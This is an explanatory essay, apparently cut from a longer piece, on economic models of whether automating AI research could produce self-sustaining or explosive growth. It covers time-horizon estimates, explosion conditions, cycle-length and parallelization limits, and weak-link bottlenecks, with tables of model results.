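Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates how fast capability grows from the length of tasks that AI can complete. The method has four steps:

1. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software and research tasks. It then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that this comes from a curve fitted to the model's success rate against human completion times. The result is the model's time horizon.
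2. Since 2023 the longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days, or grown about sevenfold a year.
3. Part of that growth came from using more computing power to train models. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to better software, the only source of growth when the stock of chips is fixed.
4. The last step converts longer horizons into a share of work. In METR's data, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of all working time, and tasks longer than eight hours for 37%. Tadepalli fits a curve to the long tasks, under which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

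Together these steps imply that better software alone cuts the human-only share of research by about 69% a year. Research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year, and comparing the two rates gives a capability return of 3.45.

The efficiency return compares the same staff growth with the fall in computing power that AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli combines four estimates and finds that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. The return is 1.07, so doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required twofold gain.

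Tadepalli then runs 200,000 simulations that vary all the inputs within plausible ranges.

| | Baseline | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | – | 49% |

The median capability return is well below the baseline because the plausible ranges for σ and for the task-length curve extend further down than up. Low efficiency alone prevents sustained acceleration in 37% of simulations, and low capability alone does so in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is the share of simulations in which acceleration occurs, not the probability of acceleration. This share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

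### Which assumptions carry the result

The next table puts other values into Tadepalli's formulas, one change at a time except in the last row.

| Assumption | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Only the estimate from the price of running AI | 1.36 | 3.45 |
| Equal weight on all four efficiency estimates | 0.92 | 3.45 |
| Computing power for experiments counted as research input | 0.80 | 2.6 |
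| Task-length curve fitted to tasks over one hour, not four | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| No substitution between tasks (σ = 0) | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| Both of the last two changes | 1.07 | 0.5 |

The efficiency return is above 1 only because Tadepalli weights the four estimates of efficiency improvement unequally. Three of them range from 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which counts only software improvements that work equally well for small and large models, is 9% a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate based on the price of running AI, because it is closest to what the growth model requires, and a sixth to each of the others. Uncertainty about the efficiency return accounts for 45% of the variation in whether acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

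The capability return has a larger margin but weaker data. Tadepalli fits the curve to 15 tasks, and the longest took people 18.5 hours. Research projects that last months lie far outside that range. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, unlike much real research, and the method treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. The topics of those 14 tasks were public, so a developer could raise its models' scores by training on similar problems, even by accident.

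The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and get a somewhat less favourable answer. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the capabilities index raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which averages 9% a point over the 16 points gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

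Both calculations concern AI research, so applying them to the whole economy raises a further problem. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI research needs from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, but improve much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. A modeller who applies the growth of capability in software tests to every industry assumes that this will not happen.

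### Picking apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but AI agents can reach only those below a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then

apples remaining = h × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

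Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples, and people have already picked half at every height. The agents can pick the remaining low apples, which are 20% of the original total, leaving 30% on the tree. After that, running more agents achieves nothing. Cunningham and Shetty write that "two agents are not as good as two humans", even if one agent is as good as one human. People then make progress at the same percentage rate per dollar as before, so the agents' contribution is a level effect. A series of better models, each reaching a little higher, could still look like steadily faster growth.

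Some evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern. An agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried around 700 changes to a small language model's training in about two days and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, one of the best human ideas saved 21% of the time, while two AI contributions saved about 1% each.

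METR (2026) used the same contest to estimate the budget at which people become better value than agents. For the best models it tested, that budget was a few thousand dollars, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the contest so far. METR had not tested the newest models, so that budget may now be higher.

Agents could also keep improving themselves without people. In a second version of the model, each generation's reach depends on how many apples earlier generations picked. Progress then sustains itself only if enough apples hang just above the agents' current reach.

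The two models differ most in what happens to a task once AI can do it. In Tadepalli's model the task recurs, so an AI system that can run a four-hour experiment keeps contributing for as long as research continues, whereas in the apple-picking model the easy discoveries run out. Real research probably includes both kinds of work, with coding and data analysis closer to the kind that recurs and the search for new ideas closer to the kind that runs out. The apple-picking model also assumes that AI labour is plentiful, so it has no equivalent of the efficiency return, which is the tighter limit in Tadepalli's results.

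### Intelligence as one input among many

Some sceptics question how much individual intelligence contributes to progress. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, yet people can now build skyscrapers and send spacecraft to the Moon. On this view, the difference comes from accumulated tools, institutions and shared knowledge, with each generation of tools helping to make the next. Computers have also been far better than people at arithmetic and memory since the mid-twentieth century. If thinking were the main obstacle to growth, the spread of computers should have sped growth up. Instead, world output growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

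The slowdown is weaker evidence than it looks, because arithmetic is only a small part of research. In Tadepalli's formula, unlimited AI labour on 10% of tasks raises research output by at most 31%. Most of the gain comes when few tasks are left for people, so this model would also predict decades of superhuman calculation with no acceleration.

The argument from history is also weaker than it seems. Many minds produced the tools and institutions, and until recently a richer world supported more people, who produced more ideas. Greater wealth stopped leading to more people when birth rates fell in rich countries. AI could restore the link between wealth and ideas, because an economy can use extra output to build more machine researchers. Growth could then accelerate even if no single machine were much cleverer than a person.

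The sceptics have a stronger case about physical inputs. If a model splits research effort into thinking and physical inputs, its result depends on how far extra thinking can replace physical inputs, and the evidence on that conflicts. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI developers between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all the computing power used for research, researchers and computing power appeared to be good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. When they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers, human or machine, achieve almost nothing without more computing power.

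## When faster improvement feeds on itself

In most of the calculations so far, the modeller decides how fast research effort grows. But if AI does the research, better AI adds to research effort, which improves AI further. This loop may only speed growth up, or it may make growth accelerate without end, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Three kinds of growth

If research effort stays fixed, the idea production function reduces to

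rate of change of A = c × A^(1−beta)

The left side is the absolute gain each year. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(−beta), so the outcome depends on the sign of beta. If beta is positive, each gain makes the next one harder and the percentage rate falls. If beta is zero, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If beta is negative, each gain makes the next one easier and the rate keeps rising, which is called superexponential growth.

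The table starts each case at 2% growth and shows efficiency as a multiple of today's level.

| Years from now | beta = 1 | beta = 0 | beta = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 6 | 100 |
| 99 | 3 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.4 | infinite |

Mathematicians call the infinite value in the last column a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. By the date of the singularity, something the model leaves out must have made it inaccurate.

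Nearly all measured values of beta are positive, but feedback can offset their effect. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A is the efficiency of its software. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. With lambda at 1, research effort adds another factor of A to the equation, so the exponent on A becomes 2 − beta. Growth is then superexponential whenever beta is below 1.

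Superexponential growth is different from explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Growth in Hanson's machine economy is explosive but not superexponential, because it stays at 45% a year. Growth in the last column of the table is superexponential from the start but takes more than ninety years to reach 30% a year.

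### The historical feedback loop

Davidson's case for taking explosive growth seriously begins with how growth has accelerated in the past. World output growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Davidson attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop in which wealth supported more people, who had more ideas, which created more wealth. The loop stopped around 1880, but AI systems that do research could restart it.

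A simple curve fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity in 2047. That date deserves little weight, because the curve doesn't account for the break in the loop, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. The mechanism is a stronger part of the argument than the date.

Experts surveyed about growth to 2100 did not expect growth this fast. All of them thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow less than 5% a year on average. But the survey gave them past growth rates only for 1900–2000, had no question about explosive growth, and did not mention advanced AI. Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

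### The condition for superexponential growth

Several kinds of research can also speed one another up. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for when this mutual speed-up produces superexponential growth. They call such growth explosive, whatever its current rate.

The work AI can do depends on effective compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the hardware and of the software. Better chips therefore help software research, and better software helps chip research. The condition follows from tracing what happens when effective compute doubles:

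1. In a field where AI does a share f of the research, research effort rises by f doublings. If f is one half, for example, effort rises by 41%.
2. Under the steady-state rule with lambda at 1, that additional effort eventually produces f ÷ beta doublings of efficiency in the field.
3. Gains in software and hardware raise effective compute directly. Gains in the rest of the economy raise output, which pays for more chips.
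4. If these effects add up to more than one doubling, each doubling of effective compute causes more than one further doubling, and growth accelerates.

The condition is therefore

sum over all sectors of (automated share ÷ beta) > 1

Davidson and colleagues use a beta of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the general economy. The hardware value matches Bloom and colleagues' estimate for computer chips.

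| Research sector | beta | Contribution if AI does 10% of the research | Contribution if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Hardware | 0.2 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| General economy | 3.1 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

If AI works only on hardware, the sum reaches one when AI does 20% of hardware research, because 5 × 0.2 is 1. If AI does the same share of software and hardware research, the sum reaches one when that share is one sixth, or about 17%.

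With automation everywhere, Davidson and colleagues put the threshold at 13%. The three research terms add up to 6.3, which alone would give a threshold of 16%. Most of the difference can come from automating the production of goods and services, which adds a term of about 1 because higher output buys more chips. A richer economy also builds more ordinary capital, which multiplies that term by about 1.5. This brings the total to roughly 7.5, and 1 ÷ 7.5 is 13%.

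Software research alone contributes exactly 1 even when AI does all of it. Growth is then exponential, but it would slow down if beta were slightly higher and accelerate if beta were slightly lower. Tadepalli's estimate of the efficiency return, 1.07, is also close to the threshold of 1.

### Why crossing the threshold may change little

These thresholds are low enough to suggest that runaway growth is close. But an economy just above the threshold accelerates so slowly that nobody might notice for decades. For example, suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, and software efficiency is growing 50% a year, compounded continuously. The time to the singularity is

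years = 1 ÷ ((1 − beta) × 0.5)

| beta for software | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 |

In every case the growth rate doubles only after half of that time has passed.

The low thresholds also depend heavily on the beta for hardware, which describes several decades in which chips improved about three-million-fold. The next such improvement may not be as easy. If beta for hardware were 1, as it is for software, AI would have to do half of the research in both fields to reach the threshold, rather than 17%.

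"Automated" also has a stricter meaning in the formula than in surveys of AI use. The automated share includes only work that expands whenever effective compute does, without adding people. A chip designer who asks a chatbot to check some code, for example, has not automated a fixed share of chip research.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

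Putting those shares into the condition gives a sum of about 1.3. Software contributes 1 and hardware 0.25, so hardware accounts for most of the amount above the threshold even though people do 95% of hardware research. Raising beta for software from 1 to 1.5 would bring the sum just below one and eliminate the singularity. Raising beta for hardware from 0.2 to 1 would leave the sum at about 1.1, so the singularity would still occur, but later.

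The result depends mostly on the assumption that AI does all software research, so the six-year figure is little guide to how long it will take to reach that point. A singularity also requires returns to research to hold up however far technology advances, with no physical ceiling. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but this does not settle how much bottlenecks would slow a more gradual transition.

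### The GATE model

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, presents a larger model of the loop between AI and the economy. Investment buys chips and pays for hardware and software research. The resulting effective compute trains AI systems to do more tasks and runs "digital workers" on tasks AI can already do. These workers raise output, which a planner like the one in DICE divides between consumption, ordinary capital and more AI.

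GATE improves the efficiency of chips and AI software but holds TFP in the rest of the economy constant. Its growth comes mainly from a much larger workforce. Epoch AI explains that if research could raise TFP, many settings would produce a singularity, in which future consumption becomes infinite and the planner's calculation breaks down. Leaving this out may make the projections too low.

The growth rates are still high. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), gives growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6–60% a year, while automation is under way. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find that growth can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do roughly 50–70%.

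They then add three obstacles. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to others. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

Growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated can't last by itself, however. In GATE, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, about as poor as in Tadepalli's baseline, so even unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks, with people moving to the rest, would make the effective workforce only about 2.5 times as large. This is a one-time gain, so growth stays high only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

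The timing is already badly wrong. The default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, while world output is still growing about 3% a year. The planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is about a quarter of world output and far more than companies spent. Adding the first two obstacles lowers the initial investment only to about 15% of output.

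The planner invests so much because the default model assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, with no need for robots or other equipment, and that investors know this. The model sets the requirement for full automation at about 10^36.5 operations of effective training compute, tens of billions of times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 possible. It describes the results as conditional projections, not its own forecasts.

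GATE also shows why the explosion condition doesn't determine when an explosion would happen. For hardware, its default ratio of lambda to beta is 5.2, close to the 5 implied by Davidson and colleagues' values. But its lambda is only 0.14, so doubling spending on hardware research speeds up progress by just 10%. In the one-sector equation, reducing lambda and beta to a seventh of their values doesn't change whether the condition is met, but the singularity takes seven times as long to arrive.

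GATE also includes a physical limit on hardware efficiency, which can rise at most 100,000-fold from its 2025 level. Research becomes less effective as chips approach that limit. After a gain of about 300-fold, the same research produces half as much growth as it would without the limit. A feedback loop that relies on hardware can therefore be strong at first and fade later.

### Ord on the length of each cycle

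The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny advance immediately helped produce the next. In practice, developers must design, train and test an AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every cycle takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite, however fast the improvements grow. A singularity requires two things:

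- The cycles must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.
- The gains from all those cycles must add up without limit.

The second condition is easy to meet, since adding the same amount in every cycle is enough. The first is much harder, because the cycles must shorten quickly enough for their total time to stay finite. If the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the first thousand cycles take about 7.5 years and the total keeps rising without limit. If the second instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth and so on, all the cycles together take about 1.64 years.

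Ord illustrates the point with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AIs working as researchers double computing speed in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no cycle can take less than three months, speed is instead 32 times its starting value after four years and 512 times after five. It continues to double every three months, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

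A minimum cycle time rules out a singularity, but growth can still be fast. The next table returns to the software example with a beta of 0.7. In the middle column, feedback is continuous, and in the last, each year's gains start to speed up research only at the end of the year.

| Years from now | Software efficiency, continuous feedback | Software efficiency, yearly feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 times | 6 times |
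| 5 | 100 times | 41 times |
| 6 | 2,200 times | 190 times |
| 7 | past the singularity | 2,100 times |
| 8 | – | 310,000 times |

Yearly cycles remove the singularity but delay a two-thousandfold gain by only about a year. Growth in the last column is still superexponential, meaning faster than exponential. Ord argues that we should expect superexponential growth without a singularity once a model includes the length of cycles. Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity. If a measure of AI capability grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, the measure would never become infinite.

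The correction matters most for hardware, which provides most of the margin above the threshold in the six-year simulation. GATE's documentation cites a finding that a new chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, so only two or three complete rounds of new factories would fit into six years. Some improvements, such as better chip designs, don't need a new factory, but Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades.

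Ord thinks a plausible path has several phases. Growth starts at today's human-driven exponential rate. It accelerates as AI shortens each cycle, then settles at a much faster exponential rate once the cycles can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off as AI approaches some upper limit. An economist who saw only the accelerating phase could easily mistake it for the start of a singularity.

The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli uses to estimate capability, could in principle become infinite because an AI system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even though the system might still be unable to do other research. Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it cannot remove a true singularity.

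Even a constant speed-up could be dramatic. Ord notes that if AI made its own development ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

### Trammell on parallel research

Cycles have a minimum length partly because some steps have to wait for others. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that growth models handle this badly. With a constant lambda, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already trillions of them. In such a model, a large enough team could make any discovery almost instantly.

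Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers work on it, the factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator would let them test many ideas at once, but somebody has to develop it first.

Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once without repeating or obstructing one another. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. Useful research effort equals whichever is smaller, the effort available or the amount that current tools can put to use. This gives three cases:

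- If the tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual result holds.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, growth still becomes superexponential, only later.
- If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

In the software example, a limit on parallel work could delay the singularity or prevent it. With a beta of 0.7 and no limit, the singularity comes after 6.7 years. If the limit binds from the start, and each doubling of software efficiency raises the amount of research that can usefully happen at once by 87% rather than 100%, the singularity comes after ten years. At 74%, it comes after twenty years. At 62%, growth is exponential and there is no singularity, and below 62%, growth slows down.

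More computing power can't remove the limit by testing every possible model. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) of them. So researchers have to use the results of earlier experiments to choose what to try next, and each training run is a sequence of steps. Faster chips shorten the time those steps take, but additional chips mostly let more runs happen at the same time.

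AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately, so the switch from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. AI could also speed up research by developing better judgement, which doesn't depend on the number of researchers. But today's copies share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

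Trammell still expects automated research to accelerate technology greatly, and thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. That history isn't enough to establish how a vastly larger machine workforce would perform, and almost nobody has measured it. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises.

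## Checking the projection for bottlenecks

A high growth projection can fail for reasons other than limits on parallel research. Even if its arithmetic is correct, it may assume that human labour, laboratory time, factories and energy will keep pace with cheap machine intelligence. A few calculations show how fast these inputs would have to grow, and how much economic growth would remain if one of them fell behind.

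### Complementary tasks and weak links

Tasks are complements when having more of one makes the others more valuable. An airline with unlimited free ticketing software, for example, still can't carry more passengers than its planes hold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold. Better onboard computers would not have saved it. The post suggests that slow organisational and political change could hold back the rest of the economy in the same way.

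Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily tasks replace one another, and Tadepalli's model uses it too. If σ is 0.3 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use only about 3% more of it relative to the rest, so its share of spending falls. If σ is 1, as in the textbook production function, its share stays the same.

The value of σ matters greatly when a task becomes almost free. If σ is 1, an unlimited amount of any task, however minor, would make output infinite, whereas if σ is below 1, the scarce tasks limit how high output can go.

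Jones gives the example of unlimited free software. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, the calculation has four steps:

1. The production function becomes a sum, 1/Y = software term + term for everything else.
2. Each term's share of the sum equals its share of spending, so the software term is 2% of 1/Y.
3. Unlimited software reduces that term to zero, which leaves 98% of the original sum.
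4. Output is the inverse of the sum, so it rises to 1 ÷ 0.98, or 1.02 times its old level.

The economy is therefore only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula, in which s is the share of GDP that becomes free:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
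|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything but one twentieth of GDP | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The second row assumes that cognitive work earns half of all labour income. Conversable Economist reports the same 19% gain from Jones's published essay, but there cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% under that assumption if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports from a later version of Jones and Tonetti's model.

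These gains are too low in one respect, because the formula keeps the amount of all other work fixed, which amounts to assuming that the people AI replaces do nothing useful afterwards. If the workers and equipment that now produce software moved to other tasks, free software would make the economy about 4% richer instead of 2%. If everyone in cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the 19% gain would become about 48%, even with no extra capital. Spread over ten years, this level effect would add about four percentage points a year to growth, but only during those years.

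Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper. Most studies of how easily machines as a whole replace workers as a whole find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between individual tasks should be lower, because those estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

Computing has become vastly cheaper, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7%, before falling, so a few years of growing spending on a new technology do not show that weak links have disappeared.

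### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to split past TFP growth into its sources. Either a person or a machine can perform each task, and a firm switches to the machine when it becomes the cheaper option. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have:

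growth of TFP = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of TFP growth. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline at no more than −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital received 35% of income. The formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches measured TFP growth.

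A baseline near zero is more plausible than it sounds, because official statistics already count rising education as an increase in labour input. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

They also calculate how much growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks.

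| Sector | Period | TFP growth a year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Share of TFP growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
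| Software and publishing | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns are lower bounds. They suggest that improving existing machines has limited value unless machines also take on new tasks, because the tasks left to people come to account for most of the costs.

The measurement of automation is the weakest part of this work. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different decades. By this estimate, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the case for automation as the main source of growth would no longer hold. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti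 put the lead at 5 points or more in every sector, but by March they had lowered this to about 3.

### Two simulated futures

The paper then simulates the future with a feedback loop. Research improves machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Weak links slow the loop because both goods and ideas require all the tasks together.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth of income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant 2% growth, or 15% higher in newer figures Jones presented in May 2026.

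In the other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The table uses the May figures.

| Year | Growth of income per person | Income compared with constant 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.7% | same |
| 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |
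| 2050 | – | 23.5 times |

In the March version of this simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That is remarkably slow for an economy in which every industry's machines improve as fast as computers do. The early figures are already wrong, since American business output grew only 2.6% in 2025. If the faster improvement began now, every date in the table would be at least six years later.

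Jones and Tonetti also try a case where machines can never do 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. But in the slower simulation, this case looks the same as full automation for about 75 years, so we can't tell from recent growth figures whether such tasks exist.

### The dispute over the pace of automation

Bayesian Investor largely accepts the model but expects faster automation, with general-purpose robots matching typical human workers around 2030 and growth reaching at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth depends on.

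Their equations show how fast automation would have to be. When capital's share of income is stable and there are no other sources of TFP growth,

growth of income per person ≈ improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3 and people improving 0.5% a year, growth of 30% requires an automation rate of about 21%, twelve times the historical average. At that rate, machines would take over half of the remaining human tasks every three to four years. The choice of σ matters less, since the required rate is 24% if σ is 0.2 and 15% if it is 0.5.

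So the critics are right that the assumptions about automation largely determine the result. Tadepalli estimates that in AI research, better software alone cuts the human share of the work by about 69% a year, which is well above the required rate. But AI research happens mostly on computers, unlike most of the economy.

Jones offers two reasons for caution. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its robot car race in 2005. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Both examples involve systems built for one kind of work. A robot that could learn most jobs might spread much faster, and the historical automation rate is of little use for estimating how fast.

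Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a broader criticism of the January version, which had output only 4% higher by 2040. Coey argues that its building blocks would have been familiar to growth economists ten years ago and that it misses several features of AI:

- **Directed research.** In the model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is holding them back.
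- **Self-improvement.** The model has a single stock of ideas, so better AI cannot speed up AI research in particular.
- **Digital workers.** AI agents could add to the supply of labour, whose slow growth is the main limit in the model.
- **Better research methods.** AI could reduce duplicated work or make it easier to build on earlier discoveries, which would change the parameters of the idea production function.

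The argument about directed research is only partly convincing. Companies had the same incentive throughout the past century, so the historical automation rate already reflects it. The model also already lets capital replace labour in any task, so adding digital workers only amounts to assuming faster automation of cognitive work. The lack of a self-improvement loop matters more, because the speed of AI research could determine how soon robots become capable. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

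### The backlog of untested hypotheses

Weak links also exist within research. A survey of working scientists suggests that testing hypotheses may be one of them.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

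The answers are self-reported, and a longer backlog could simply mean that scientists have more good ideas. But the answers show why a modeller should not convert saved time directly into faster progress. In a 40-hour week, seven saved hours would allow at most 21% more research, and only if laboratories could run 21% more experiments.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Economic data might give some warning of runaway growth. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that if computing can easily replace other inputs, the effects of falling computing prices should appear in the data long before growth explodes. He found no sign of an approaching singularity in most of the tests.

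The next table applies four such tests to newer American data from Jones and Tonetti and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Expected sign | Recent data | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | Output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since 2019, compared with 2.2% since 1947. TFP grew 0.8% in 2025. | No |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 | Partly |
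| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | In 2025 capital grew 2.7% and output 2.6%. | No |
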